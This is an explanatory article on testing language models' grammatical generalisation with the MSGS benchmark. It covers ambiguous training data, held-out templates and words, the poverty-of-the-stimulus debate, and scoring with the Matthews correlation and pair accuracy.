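# Testing grammatical generalisation with held-out sentence templates and words

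## What the test is for

In an ambiguous-training experiment, researchers teach a language model to sort sentences into two classes, using only examples that fit two rules at once. One rule is grammatical and concerns, say, the form of the main verb. The other is superficial, such as whether the word "the" appears, and a person could check it without knowing any English. The researchers then test the model on new sentences where the two rules give opposite answers, to see which way it generalised.

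The test has a practical use because researchers can learn little from a high score on an ordinary test about how a model reached it. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, point out that language models' training data contains accidental regularities, and that models shown to encode grammar sometimes rely on those regularities instead. To study this under controlled conditions, they built the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS, pronounced "messages"), a collection of twenty ambiguous tasks in English.

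### The basic terms

The models in MSGS learn in two stages. In pretraining, a network learns to predict words in a large body of raw text, which requires no labelling. In fine-tuning, researchers train the same network further on sentences labelled for a single task. RoBERTa, the 2019 model that MSGS examines, fills in missing words during pretraining. In fine-tuning, it might learn to give the label 1 to "Cats who eat mice are purring" and 0 to "Cats who are eating mice purr". The fine-tuned network is a classifier that gives each sentence one of two labels.

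Tasks like this need tens of thousands of sentences, so a program generates them. It fills the slots in a template, or sentence pattern, such as "[animals] who [verb] [animals] are [verb]-ing", with words from a list. The list behind MSGS has over 3,000 entries with grammatical labels, which keep the sentences grammatical but don't ensure that they make sense ("The lawyer was sinking all canoes"). This should do no harm, since none of the features under study depends on whether a sentence is plausible.

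A linguistic feature is a grammatical property of a sentence. The pair about cats differs in whether the main verb ends in "-ing". Both sentences contain an "-ing" word, so a reader has to know which verb belongs to the main clause to tell them apart. The other linguistic features in MSGS are whether a sentence contains an adjective, whether it contains an irregular past verb such as "slept", and whether it has the structure of "Sue is eager to sleep" rather than "Sue is likely to sleep" ("eager" describes Sue, while "likely" describes the sleeping).

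A surface feature is a property that can be read directly from the string of words, such as whether the sentence contains "the". The other four in MSGS are whether "the" is the first word, whether "the" comes before "a", whether the sentence exceeds a certain length, and whether it is in title case. Pairing each of the four linguistic features with each of the five surface features gives the twenty tasks. Surface features can still take a model some work to detect. RoBERTa splits words into fragments before processing them, so even counting words takes some work.

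### Two rules for one question

English yes/no questions are the standard example of how training sentences can fit two rules. In *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018) start from "My walrus can giggle" and its question, "Can my walrus giggle?" The word "can" is an auxiliary, a helping verb like "will", "is" or "do". A learner who sees only this pair might conclude that English forms questions by moving the main verb's auxiliary to the front. This is called the hierarchical rule because it refers to the sentence's phrase structure. The learner might equally settle on the linear rule, which moves whichever auxiliary comes first and refers only to word order.

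With one auxiliary there is nothing to choose between them. A second auxiliary need not separate them either: in "The newts do see my yak who does fly", the main auxiliary is also the first. The rules part ways when a relative clause, a clause that modifies a noun, sits inside the subject:

- The statement is "My walrus that will eat can giggle."
- The hierarchical rule gives "Can my walrus that will eat giggle?"
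- The linear rule gives "Will my walrus that eat can giggle?"

The hierarchical rule treats "my walrus that will eat" as one unit, whatever its length, and moves the auxiliary that comes after it. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, which produces an ungrammatical question. Sentences that distinguish the two rules are rare in ordinary speech. *How poor is the stimulus?* (Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues, 2023) observes that nearly all naturally occurring yes/no questions fit both.

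They also fit many others. *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments* (Legate and Yang, 2002) lists some: move the last auxiliary, move the auxiliary that most closely follows a noun, move the auxiliary whose position in the sentence is a prime number. (The prime-number rule fits "My walrus can giggle" because "can" is the third word.) Any finite set of examples is compatible with infinitely many rules, so something in the learner, called its inductive bias, has to favour one over the rest. *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) gives the example of a learner who hears that a blue triangle is a "blick". The example supports both meanings equally, so a learner biased towards shape will take "blick" to mean triangle, and one biased towards colour will take it to mean a blue thing.

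### From children to networks

The question example comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who first used it in 1965 and returned to it for decades. His argument about children is now known as the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. In *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?*, Warstadt and Bowman (2020) set out its premises. People arrive at grammatical hypotheses either through innate biases or by learning from data. Children favour structural hypotheses over linear ones that are just as simple, but the speech they hear favours neither. The argument's conclusion is that the preference is innate.

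Most critics have disputed the claim about what children hear. Chomsky held that a person might go most of a lifetime without hearing a question that separates the two rules. Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, searched the *Wall Street Journal* and found their first relevant example by the fifteenth question. The 180th was a clear yes/no case, "Is what I'm doing in the shareholders' best interest?" Legate and Yang replied that children do not learn from the *Wall Street Journal*. In 46,499 adult sentences from recordings of one child, Nina, they found no yes/no questions of the critical type and fourteen questions with words like "where" and "what" that might serve as evidence instead, or about 0.03% of the sentences. They compared this with the evidence that English requires an overt subject, a rule children master at around three. The decisive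 evidence for that rule makes up about 1.2% of what adults say. Their comparison assumes that two things learned at the same age need about the same amount of evidence, which is debatable, but the counts themselves make it hard to argue that direct evidence is plentiful.

Researchers still disagree about indirect evidence, since many other constructions could teach a child that grammar follows phrase structure. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) treat it as an open question how much a learner without innate syntax can get from child-sized input. Researchers also disagree about what the child has to learn. In *Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited*, which Chomsky co-wrote, Berwick, Pietroski and colleagues (2011) emphasise meaning. English speakers know that "Can eagles that fly eat?" is about the ability to eat and cannot be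 about the ability to fly. A learner could produce all the right word strings without knowing this, so an experiment that scores only word order or class labels covers only part of what the original argument was about.

Researchers can avoid the dispute over what children hear by deliberately limiting what learners hear in an experiment. Wilson (2006), in *Learning Phonology With Substantive Bias*, did this with sounds and called it the poverty of the stimulus method. Twenty-two students learned a spoken game in which "k" turns into "ch" and "g" into "j" before a certain vowel. Half of them heard the change before the vowel of "cape" and never heard "k" or "g" before the vowel of "keep". The other half had the two vowels reversed. After 32 examples and a two-minute break spent on arithmetic, each student responded to a set of 80 made-up words that covered both vowels.

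The two groups generalised differently. Students who had learned the change before the "cape" vowel turned "g" into "j" in 49% of test words with that vowel, and in 48% of words with the "keep" vowel, a combination the game had withheld. Students who had learned it before the "keep" vowel made the change in 52% of words with that vowel, but in only 14% of words with the "cape" vowel. Each group had only eleven students, and the standard errors are about ten percentage points, but the gap between the groups on the withheld vowels is much wider than that. The result also matches a pattern across the world's languages, where a change of this kind before the "cape" vowel usually comes with the same change before the "keep" vowel, but not the reverse. Since the two groups had mirror-image training, the asymmetry must come from something the students brought with them. Wilson adds that adults bring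 a good deal of earlier knowledge to such a task. A pretrained language model has also learned a good deal before it is tested.

The networks that McCoy and colleagues studied in 2018 and 2020 had no pretraining on natural text. In the 2018 study, each network learned from 120,000 sentences in a miniature English of 66 words, and a marker at the end of each sentence showed whether to repeat the sentence or turn it into a question. The training set left out only the questions formed from statements with a relative clause on the subject. It included such statements for repetition, so that the sentence type would not be new to the network during the test. It also included questions formed from statements with a relative clause on the object, and these questions contradict the "last auxiliary" rule. In the test, the network had to produce the withheld questions, and the first word of its output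 showed which auxiliary it had moved. For the 2020 study, McCoy and colleagues added a second task, changing the tense of a verb, reasoning that a preference that appears in only one task is probably due to that task.

Warstadt and Bowman applied the design to BERT, a pretrained model widely used at the time, and had it classify questions as acceptable or unacceptable instead of producing them. MSGS followed in the same year. By then the aim had moved some way from Chomsky's. The model had already been trained on a large amount of English, and the experiment measured how that training had affected its biases.

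### Why a held-out sample is a weak test

The usual way to check a classifier is to set aside a random share of the data before training and test on it afterwards. For generated sentences, this check has two flaws that need different fixes.

If every training sentence fits both the linear and the hierarchical rule, so does every sentence in a random test sample from the same generator, and a classifier gets the same score whichever rule it follows. In the 2020 study by McCoy and colleagues, one type of network had a median score of 100% on ordinary test sentences but put the main auxiliary first in only 1% of the withheld questions. The solution is to test on disambiguating sentences, to which the two rules assign opposite labels.

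The other defect is that the held-out sentences share their templates and words with the training set. For example, one template produces "Cats who eat mice are purring" and "Cats who are eating mice purr". A classifier can label every sentence of this form correctly by checking whether the last word ends in "-ing", without identifying the main verb. New nouns and verbs in the same slots would not expose this shortcut. Similarly, if the task is to spot irregular past verbs and the same few dozen verbs appear in training and test, a classifier can simply memorise them. Warstadt and colleagues note that classifiers under these conditions can score perfectly even when the labels are random. Disambiguating sentences alone do not solve this problem, because a shortcut tied to one template can happen to agree with the linguistic rule on all of them. MSGS therefore draws its test sentences from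 templates that do not appear in training and, where the task depends on particular words, uses words that do not appear there either.

The ordinary held-out score still has a modest use. Warstadt and Bowman report over 90% accuracy on held-out pairs from the training templates in each of their experiments, and they take this as a sign that the classifiers had learned some generalisation consistent with the training data, although the score doesn't identify which one.

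### Representing, preferring and following a rule

People discussing these tests often confuse three questions: whether a model represents a feature, whether it prefers that feature when another fits equally well, and whether it has learned a general rule.

A model represents a feature if its internal state carries the information in a usable form. Researchers can check this unambiguously by training a classifier on that feature alone. In 2018, McCoy and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the main auxiliary off the networks' internal encodings of sentences. This worked well for several types of network, but most of those networks still moved the first auxiliary when they formed a question, so they did not use the structural information they had encoded. A model can therefore do poorly on disambiguating sentences even if it represents the grammatical feature, and finding the feature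 does not predict what the model will do with it.

"Preference" here means that, after ambiguous training, the model's answers track one feature rather than the other. The term implies nothing about wishes or deliberation. A preference is between two particular features, so a model that favours verb form over title case might still favour the word "the" over verb form. The comparison only makes sense if the model represents both features, which is why Warstadt and colleagues test each one separately before testing which the model prefers.

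The hardest of these to establish is whether a model has learned a general rule. A network that turns "My walrus that will eat can giggle" into a question beginning with "can" may have moved the main auxiliary or the last one, since "can" is both. Training examples can exclude the last-auxiliary rule, as those with relative clauses on the object do. But other rules will agree with the hierarchical rule, which moves the main auxiliary, on every sentence in the test, and experimenters can exclude only the rules they think of. Warstadt and Bowman consider the design fundamentally limited because it cannot establish that a model has adopted any particular generalisation.

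## The paired sentences and how they are scored

MSGS sentences come in sets of eight, which Warstadt and colleagues call paradigms. Each paradigm has one sentence for every combination of three two-way properties: whether the sentence has the linguistic feature, whether it has the surface feature, and whether it comes from the templates that supply the training data (in-domain) or from templates that the classifier never trains on (out-of-domain).

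The table shows a shortened paradigm. The linguistic feature is whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and the surface feature is whether the sentence contains "the". A 1 means the sentence has the feature.

| Domain | Use | Main verb in "-ing" | Contains "the" | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In | Training | 1 | 1 | These men weren't hating that this person destroyed the vase. |
| In | Training | 0 | 0 | These men hated that this person was destroying some vase. |
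| In | Inoculation | 1 | 0 | These men weren't hating that this person destroyed some vase. |
| In | Inoculation | 0 | 1 | These men hated that this person was destroying the vase. |
| Out | Test | 1 | 0 | These reports that students built that school were impressing children. |
| Out | Test | 0 | 1 | These reports that students were building the school had impressed children. |
| Out | Auxiliary | 1 | 1 | These reports that students built the school were impressing children. |
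| Out | Auxiliary | 0 | 0 | These reports that students were building that school had impressed children. |

The main verb is "hate" in the first four sentences and "impress" in the last four. The other verb in each sentence is in a clause that begins with "that".

### Four pairs with four uses

In the training pair, the two feature columns agree, so either rule fits. In the test pair they disagree and the label follows the main verb, so a classifier that relies on "the" will get both sentences wrong.

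The inoculation pair has the same disagreement but uses the training templates. In some experiments, Warstadt and colleagues replace 10, 30 or 100 of the 10,000 training sentences (0.1%, 0.3% or 1%) with inoculation sentences, always with the linguistic label, to find out how much evidence it takes to move a model towards the linguistic rule. The auxiliary pair uses the test templates but keeps the two features in agreement, to check whether a classifier can handle the new templates.

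The training data is ambiguous only because some sentences are left out. The full set of four in-domain sentences shows no connection between verb form and "the", because of the two with a main verb in "-ing", one contains "the" and one doesn't. The connection appears only when the researchers train on two of the four. This makes the data convenient to build, because the program can use the other two combinations for the cases where the rules conflict and doesn't need a special kind of sentence.

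MSGS also has a control task for each single feature. These tasks have no second feature to vary, so each paradigm has four sentences, two from each domain.

### What the pairs hold constant

The two sentences in a pair share a template and nearly all their words. Both training sentences in the table mention men, a person and a vase, and both contain the verbs "hate" and "destroy", so none of these words can predict the label. As with the earlier pair about cats, each sentence has exactly one "-ing" verb, so the presence of an "-ing" verb can't predict the label either. Every pair has one sentence of each class, so the classes are the same size.

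The match is not perfect, though. "Weren't hating" contains a negation and "hated" does not, and the test pair replaces "were impressing" with "had impressed". Such a difference helps a classifier only if it occurs with the same label across thousands of paradigms. Random word choice should prevent this for negation, but it can't for anything the feature itself requires. For example, an "-ing" main verb needs a form of "be" in front of it, so a classifier could detect the main clause's "be" instead of the verb ending. It would still have to identify the main clause, so this substitute is fairly harmless.

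How closely the paired sentences match also depends on the features. To vary length, Warstadt and colleagues attach subordinate clauses of different lengths, such as "If Sue wakes", so the longer sentence has several words that the shorter one lacks. Title case changes the first letter of many words. For adjectives, a classifier might learn to detect any single lowercase word after "was", such as "tall", so the out-of-domain sentences include nouns in the same position, as in "Lincoln was president".

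Later users of MSGS have not always kept the pairs intact. The BabyLM Challenge is a competition for language models trained on about as many words as a child hears. To adapt their evaluation data, including MSGS, to these small models, the organisers removed every example containing a word that occurs fewer than twice in the smaller training corpus (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023, *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*). This filter could remove a sentence because of "impressing" and keep its partner with "impressed". The remaining sentences are still usable, but the classes are no longer guaranteed to be equal in size.

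### Separating the new template from the conflict

Warstadt and Bowman's earlier experiments on BERT used sets of four sentences. One set for yes/no questions looks like this:

- **Training:** "Has the man who is going seen the cat?" is acceptable, and "Is the man who going has seen the cat?" is not.
- **Test:** "Has the man seen the cat who is going?" is acceptable, and "Is the man has seen the cat who going?" is not.

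The competing linear rule here is to move the last auxiliary. The training pair is based on the statement "The man who is going has seen the cat", in which "has" is both the main auxiliary and the last one. The test pair is based on "The man has seen the cat who is going". The relative clause is now at the end, so the last auxiliary is "is", while the main auxiliary is still "has".

That one change puts the relative clause in a position that never occurred in the fine-tuning data, and it also makes the two rules disagree. If the classifier does badly on the test, it may have learned the linear rule, or it may handle relative clauses on objects poorly. The set has no sentences where the clause is in the new position but the rules still agree, so the experiment can't tell these explanations apart. This mostly makes failures hard to interpret, since a classifier that gets nearly every test pair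 right has evidently handled both the new position and the conflict between the rules.

The same confound appears in other experiments of this family. *How to Plant Trees in Language Models* (2023) trained models to turn active sentences into passive ones. In a sentence like "The newt admired the yak", the noun that moves to the front is both the object and the second noun. The test adds a phrase to the subject, as in "The newt near the walrus admired the yak", so that the second noun is "walrus" and the object comes third. A model that moves the second noun will fail on this sentence, but so might a model that can't handle long subjects.

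When a model writes out its answer, its errors can help explain a low score. McCoy and colleagues found in their 2020 study of question formation that most networks rarely produced exactly the question that either rule predicts, because they cut sentences short or confused similar words. They therefore scored only the first word. For most networks, that word was one of the two candidate auxiliaries over 98% of the time. A network that had broken down completely would presumably have started some questions with other words, so a low score could reasonably count as evidence for the linear rule.

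On an MSGS test sentence, the linguistic rule gives one label and the surface rule gives the other. These are the only two labels, so the classifier's answer always agrees with one of the rules, even if it is guessing. It therefore matters that MSGS varies the template and the conflict between the rules independently. The inoculation sentences have the conflict but no new templates, the auxiliary sentences have new templates but no conflict, and the test sentences have both.

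Warstadt and colleagues can do this because their surface features have little to do with sentence structure. Replacing "some vase" with "the vase" can create or remove the conflict in any template. The drawback is that the competing surface rule is rather artificial. A learner might try "move the last auxiliary" to form English questions, but nobody would propose that verb forms depend on the word "the". MSGS is therefore better suited to testing whether a model relies on accidental regularities in its training data than to answering the question about children that started this line of work.

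### The linguistic bias score

Warstadt and colleagues summarise a classifier's answers on the test sentences in one number, the linguistic bias score. It is the Matthews correlation between the answers and the linguistic labels. To calculate it, take the linguistic label as correct and count four outcomes:

- *TP* (true positives): the label is 1 and the classifier answers 1.
- *FN* (false negatives): the label is 1 and the classifier answers 0.
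- *TN* (true negatives): the label is 0 and the classifier answers 0.
- *FP* (false positives): the label is 0 and the classifier answers 1.

The score is then

$$\frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

If a classifier labels 900 sentences of each class correctly in a test set of 1,000 pairs, then *TP* and *TN* are 900, and *FP* and *FN* are 100. The numerator is 900 × 900 − 100 × 100 = 800,000. Each bracket in the denominator is 1,000, so the square root is 1,000,000 and the score is 0.8. The accuracy is 1,800 out of 2,000, or 0.9.

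When the classes are equal in size and the classifier makes the same number of errors in each, the score is twice the accuracy minus one. An accuracy of 75% gives 0.5, and an accuracy of 10% gives −0.8. Uneven errors change the score only a little. For example, a classifier that gets all 1,000 sentences of one class right and 800 of the 1,000 in the other has an accuracy of 90% and a score of 0.82, compared with 0.8 if its errors were evenly split.

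The usual argument for the Matthews correlation concerns unequal classes. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, describe a test on 91 sick and 9 healthy people that correctly identifies 90 of the sick and none of the healthy. Its accuracy is 90%, but its Matthews correlation is −0.03, which reflects much better that the test is useless. This problem can't arise with complete MSGS pairs because the classes are equal. Here the measure mainly adds a convenient scale, with the linguistic rule at one end, the surface rule at the other and zero in the middle.

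### Pair accuracy

Warstadt and Bowman used a stricter measure, the share of pairs in which the classifier labels both sentences correctly. The classifier receives one sentence at a time, so it can give both sentences in a pair the same label. There are therefore four ways to label a pair and only one is correct, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time.

Unlike the linguistic bias score, pair accuracy depends on how errors are distributed across pairs. The classifier with 100 errors in each class has a pair accuracy of 90% if the errors fall in the same 100 pairs and 80% if they fall in 200 different pairs, but its linguistic bias score is 0.8 in both cases.

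The 25% chance level for pair accuracy is easy to confuse with the 50% of a more common kind of paired test. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) uses the more common kind. The researchers still train models on ambiguous and disambiguating text, but instead of using a classifier, they compare the probabilities that a language model assigns to two versions of a sentence, such as "Dogs on the donkey play the cello" and the same sentence with "plays". A model that guesses is right half the time. The final training stage used English text without sentences that separate the two agreement rules. Models trained on such sentences in an earlier stage, also in English, preferred the grammatical version in 61.5% of pairs on the main benchmark, compared with 56.0% for models that were not. The 56.0% is only slightly better than guessing in this test, although it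 would be more than double the chance level for pair accuracy.

### Three ways to score zero

Classifiers that behave very differently can all have a linguistic bias score of about 0. The table compares three such classifiers on 1,000 test pairs, along with classifiers that follow one rule throughout.

| Classifier | Both right | One right | Both wrong | Linguistic bias score | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
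| Always answers "yes" | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Guesses | about 250 | about 500 | about 250 | about 0 | about 25% |
| Follows each rule on half the pairs | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 50% |
| Always follows the linguistic rule | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Always follows the surface rule | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | −1 | 0% |

The classifier that always answers "yes" gets exactly one sentence right in every pair. It never answers "no", so *TN* and *FN* are both zero and the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. Chicco and Jurman replace the zeros with a very small number, and the result approaches 0 as that number shrinks.

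With 2,000 sentences, all four counts for the classifier that guesses are around 500, so the two products in the numerator roughly cancel. Its score would rarely be more than about 0.04 from zero.

The classifier that follows each rule on half the pairs also has four counts of 500, this time exactly. But its behaviour need not be random, since it might always use the main verb in one test template and always use "the" in another. The thesis *Linguistic Structure Induction from Language Models* (2024) takes a score of 0 on these tasks to mean no clear preference, "suggesting random behavior". "No clear preference" is fair if it means no preference overall, but a score of 0 doesn't show that the behaviour is random. Pair accuracy is needed to distinguish random guessing from two rules applied consistently to different sentences.

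In Warstadt and Bowman's task on reflexive pronouns, some runs came close to this mixture. They got only about half the test pairs right and tended to follow the linear rule on the other half. Unlike the surface rules in MSGS, this linear rule can accept both sentences in a pair. It accepts a sentence if any noun before the pronoun matches it, so it accepts both "The boy that loves ladies talks to himself" and the ungrammatical version with "themselves". A classifier that follows this rule on half the pairs and the grammatical rule on the rest accepts all the good sentences and half the bad ones. Its pair accuracy is 50%, as in the table, but its Matthews correlation is 0.58. If it followed the linear rule everywhere, the correlation would be 0. A correlation of −1 indicates the rival rule only where that rule reverses both labels in every pair, as the surface rules in MSGS do.

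Pair accuracy doesn't distinguish a classifier that always answers "yes" from one that reverses every pair, since both score 0%. Warstadt and Bowman ran into this problem with words like "any", where the median run had a pair accuracy of practically 0%. Only 6 of the 20 runs sorted the test pairs consistently, and those runs reversed the labels. Reporting how many pairs had exactly one sentence classified correctly would separate the two cases.

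### Scores of 1 and −1

A score of 1 means that the classifier gave every test sentence its linguistic label. Since the surface rule gives the opposite label each time, the classifier can't have been relying on "the", but this doesn't exclude every other rule. The score also doesn't measure how much grammar a model knows. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, point out that MSGS doesn't really show whether a model has learned a particular construction. They still consider it relevant to debates about children, because a learner with an early bias towards syntactic rules might learn syntax more robustly.

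A score of −1 means that the classifier separates the two classes perfectly but gives each the wrong label. A model that couldn't tell the sentences apart would score about 0. The classifier has probably learned to look for "the", so Warstadt and colleagues interpret −1 as a systematic surface bias.

A classifier could also score −1 on the sentences in the first table without using the word "the". In both training sentences the main verb comes first, so the rule "the first verb ends in '-ing'" fits them. In the test sentences the first verb is the one inside the "that" clause, so this rule wrongly gives 0 to the sentence with "built" and 1 to the sentence with "were building". The full task varies the order of clauses, which should make this shortcut unreliable in training. If a shortcut of this kind does survive, the auxiliary sentences reveal it, because a classifier that looks for "the"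 gets them right and one that checks the first verb gets them wrong.

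## Separating training templates from test templates

If MSGS drew its test sentences from the training templates, a classifier could get a perfect linguistic bias score just by checking whether the first verb ends in "-ing". In the sample paradigm, this shortcut classifies every in-domain sentence correctly and fails on the out-of-domain sentences only because their templates put another verb first.

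### Three rules on eight sentences

The table shows how each of three rules labels the eight sentences. "First verb" ignores helping verbs, so the first verb in "weren't hating" is "hating".

| Domain | Use | Verbs and object | Main verb in "-ing" | Contains "the" | First verb in "-ing" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In | Training | weren't hating … destroyed the vase | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| In | Training | hated … was destroying some vase | 0 | 0 | 0 |
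| In | Inoculation | weren't hating … destroyed some vase | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| In | Inoculation | hated … was destroying the vase | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Out | Test | built that school … were impressing | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Out | Test | were building the school … had impressed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Out | Auxiliary | built the school … were impressing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Out | Auxiliary | were building that school … had impressed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

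All three rules fit the training pair, and both the "the" rule and the first-verb rule score −1 on the test pair. Of these two, only the first-verb rule gets the auxiliary pair wrong, and only the "the" rule gets the inoculation pair wrong. Warstadt and colleagues report scores on both kinds of sentence, so readers can check which explanation fits a low test score.

The table also shows a limit of inoculation. The first-verb rule labels every inoculation sentence correctly, because those sentences use the training templates. Adding more of them penalises the "the" rule but does not favour the main verb over the first verb. If these were the only templates, a classifier could stop relying on "the" and still score −1.

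This applies to the printed paradigm but not to MSGS as a whole, where a single training template like "Cats who eat mice are purring" would contradict the first-verb rule. Some other rules fit all eight sentences, so the printed paradigm can't exclude them.

### How MSGS divides its templates

Warstadt and colleagues divide the templates differently for each feature. For the main-verb feature, every sentence has one or two embedded clauses (clauses inside another clause), and the sentences fall into six types. In one type, a relative clause contains another relative clause. In another, a verb takes a "that" clause, as in "hated that this person destroyed the vase". Each type has several templates, which put the clauses in different positions. The training sentences come from some of the types and the test sentences from the rest.

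This division blocks shortcuts that depend on one type of clause. In the printed training sentences, for example, a classifier could check whether the word before "that" ends in "-ing", which separates "hating that" from "hated that". In the test sentences, the word before the first "that" is the noun "reports", so the classifier would answer "no" every time and score 0. The first-verb rule scores −1 on the same sentences, so two shortcuts that work equally well in training can produce different test scores.

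For the feature "contains 'the'", the printed training sentences have "the" before the last noun, "vase", but the test sentences have it in the middle, before "school". A classifier that had learned to check only the last noun would miss "the" in both test sentences. It too would answer "no" every time and score 0, even though it had learned a version of the surface rule. Only a classifier that looks for "the" anywhere in the sentence would reach −1.

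The feature "'the' comes before 'a'" allows a neater division between training and test templates. These sentences generally have four determiners, words such as "the", "a" and "some" that introduce a noun. There are six ways to place "the" before "a" in four slots, and Warstadt and colleagues use some of them for training and others for the test. If the training sentences used only the three arrangements with "the" in the first slot, a classifier could check the first determiner and ignore "a". It would then misclassify test sentences with the other three arrangements. When the feature is whether "the" is the first word, the training and test sentences differ in the order or position of their clauses.

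The adjective task has 19 templates, which cover all the grammatical combinations of a noun, an adjective, a name and a phrase of place such as "in the park". "Sue is the tall actress in the park" comes from one template and "The actress is Sue" from another. Some templates contain an adjective and others don't, so a classifier could learn which training templates go with "yes" without knowing what an adjective is. Memorising them doesn't help on the test, which uses different templates.

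The shortcut of looking for a single lowercase word after "was" could still work on the new templates. One-word nouns such as "president" block it, but Warstadt and colleagues added them only to the out-of-domain sentences. Because the training data has no such nouns, a classifier has to rely on something it learned in pretraining to get "Lincoln was president" right. This makes the task a stricter test of whether the model represents adjectives, but it also means that the training data is consistent with more than one rule even when no surface feature competes with the adjective.

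Dividing the templates gives less protection for the "eager" and "likely" feature. The sentences use three kinds of predicate: adjectives, verbs that relate the lower verb to their subject, and verbs that relate it to their object. All three kinds appear in both domains, so most of the protection comes from dividing the words.

### New templates and familiar structures in new roles

The out-of-domain templates in MSGS are not used in fine-tuning, although RoBERTa may have been pretrained on similar sentences. McCoy and colleagues withheld less in their question-formation experiments. They trained networks to repeat many statements like "the newts who don't fly do see my yak", but never to turn statements of this kind into questions until the test.

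A test that puts a familiar structure in a new role is still hard. In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) used the same arrangement with 100,000 training examples and gave their networks a form of memory suited to nested structure. One of these networks produced 32% of the withheld questions entirely correctly, compared with a typical 0% in earlier work.

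Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis found in *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) that removing the familiar sentences changes the outcome. They trained small networks from scratch on three versions of the data, all containing the same questions. One version had no statements to repeat, one had only statements with a relative clause on the subject, and one had only statements with an uninterrupted main clause. All 50 runs on each version scored 100% on new questions of the types used in training. On the withheld questions, the runs trained to repeat statements with a relative clause on the subject strongly favoured the hierarchical rule, and none of the other runs learned it.

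A network can fail to learn the hierarchical rule without learning the linear one, as another of their comparisons shows. The networks repeated 50,000 statements, of which either 1% (about 500) or none had a relative clause on the subject. With 1%, they moved the first auxiliary in the withheld questions and scored 0%. The networks that saw no such clauses scored about 25%, which is what random guessing gives on this task, so they were following no rule.

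This is a good reason to let a network see the structure before the test, since a low score is then more likely to reflect a rule. But in the experiments of Qin and colleagues, the same statements also push the networks towards the hierarchical rule. A high score on the withheld questions therefore depends partly on what the networks repeated, not just on their design.

### How different a test template should be

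An unseen syntactic form can be nearly identical to one in the training set or quite unlike all of them, but researchers usually treat novelty as yes-or-no. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024), for example, describes hierarchical generalisation as the ability to handle unseen forms, and contrasts this with an ordinary test set that keeps the forms used in training.

Qin and colleagues measure the difference between templates with tree-edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one sentence's syntax tree into another's. "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples" have a distance of zero because they differ only in their words. In one experiment, all the statements that the networks repeated had the same syntax tree, with a relative clause on the subject. The networks formed withheld questions correctly when the tree was the same or similar, but their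 accuracy fell as the distance grew, down to the 25% expected from random guessing. When the statements had five different trees, accuracy no longer depended on distance.

If the test had included only nearby templates, the networks trained on a single tree would have appeared to follow the hierarchical rule, even though they applied it only to sentences that resembled ones they had seen.

How different the test templates must be from the training templates therefore depends on how varied the training templates are. In a larger comparison, Qin and colleagues found that networks memorised particular structures when the statements had fewer than five trees, and reliably learned the hierarchical rule when they had at least 50. Between five and 20 trees, results varied from run to run. These thresholds apply to small networks with a 72-word vocabulary and no pretraining, so they don't show that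 the 19 adjective templates in MSGS are too few for RoBERTa, which was pretrained on a great deal of English.

Sentence length is an easier measure of the distance between training and test templates. In *Which Word Orders Facilitate Length Generalization in LMs?*, El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2025) use it to compare 96 artificial languages that differ in word order. They trained language models on sentences of 3 to 8 words and tested them on sentences of 9 to 10 words and 11 to 20 words. The models' preferences for some word orders were clearer on these longer sentences than on new sentences of 3 to 8 words. The models also generalised better to long sentences in word orders that are common among the world's languages.

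Separating training templates from test templates is difficult mostly because new templates can be made by combining familiar material. El-Naggar and colleagues made their longest templates by joining shorter ones end to end, or by inserting one into another with a conjunction, and then kept only the grammatical results. A 20-word template can therefore be new as a whole even though all its parts are familiar. It is also longer, so a model might fail on it because of its length rather than because the model learned the wrong pattern.

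### Training on simple syntax and testing on complex syntax

Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, show that a model can pass one template split and do worse on a more demanding one. They worked with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. The model was BERT, and they studied two kinds of inference:

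- **Datives:** "I baked him a cake" implies "I baked a cake for him".
- **Numbers:** "There are 3 apples on the table" implies "There are more than 2 apples on the table".

The dative examples also include false conclusions. If some allies have "promised to lend Italy some of their land", it does not follow that they have promised to lend Italy.

Rozen and colleagues made the templates by taking sentences from an existing dataset and replacing at least four phrases in each with slots. Crowd workers supplied phrases for the slots. A template counted as simple if it had fewer than 16 words and the dative verb or number was fewer than four levels deep in the syntax tree. It counted as complex if it had more than 25 words and the verb or number was more than six levels deep. The rest were medium. This gave 28 dative templates (10 simple, 9 medium and 9 complex) and 30 number templates (9 simple,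 12 medium and 9 complex).

After training on a general natural language inference dataset, BERT was only 51% accurate on the dative examples because it almost always answered that the second sentence followed from the first. Rozen and colleagues first used an ordinary template split, in which no template appeared in both the training and test sets, but both sets contained simple, medium and complex templates. After BERT trained on up to 4,000 dative examples, its accuracy on examples where the second sentence did not follow rose from nearly zero to 90%, about as high as on those where it did. This result suggested that BERT had learned how datives work.

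The next split was by complexity. For datives, BERT did well on new simple templates whether it had trained on simple or complex ones. On complex templates, it did worse after training on simple ones than after training on other complex ones. For numbers, complexity made little difference, with a gap of at most 3.2 percentage points once BERT had seen 3,000 examples.

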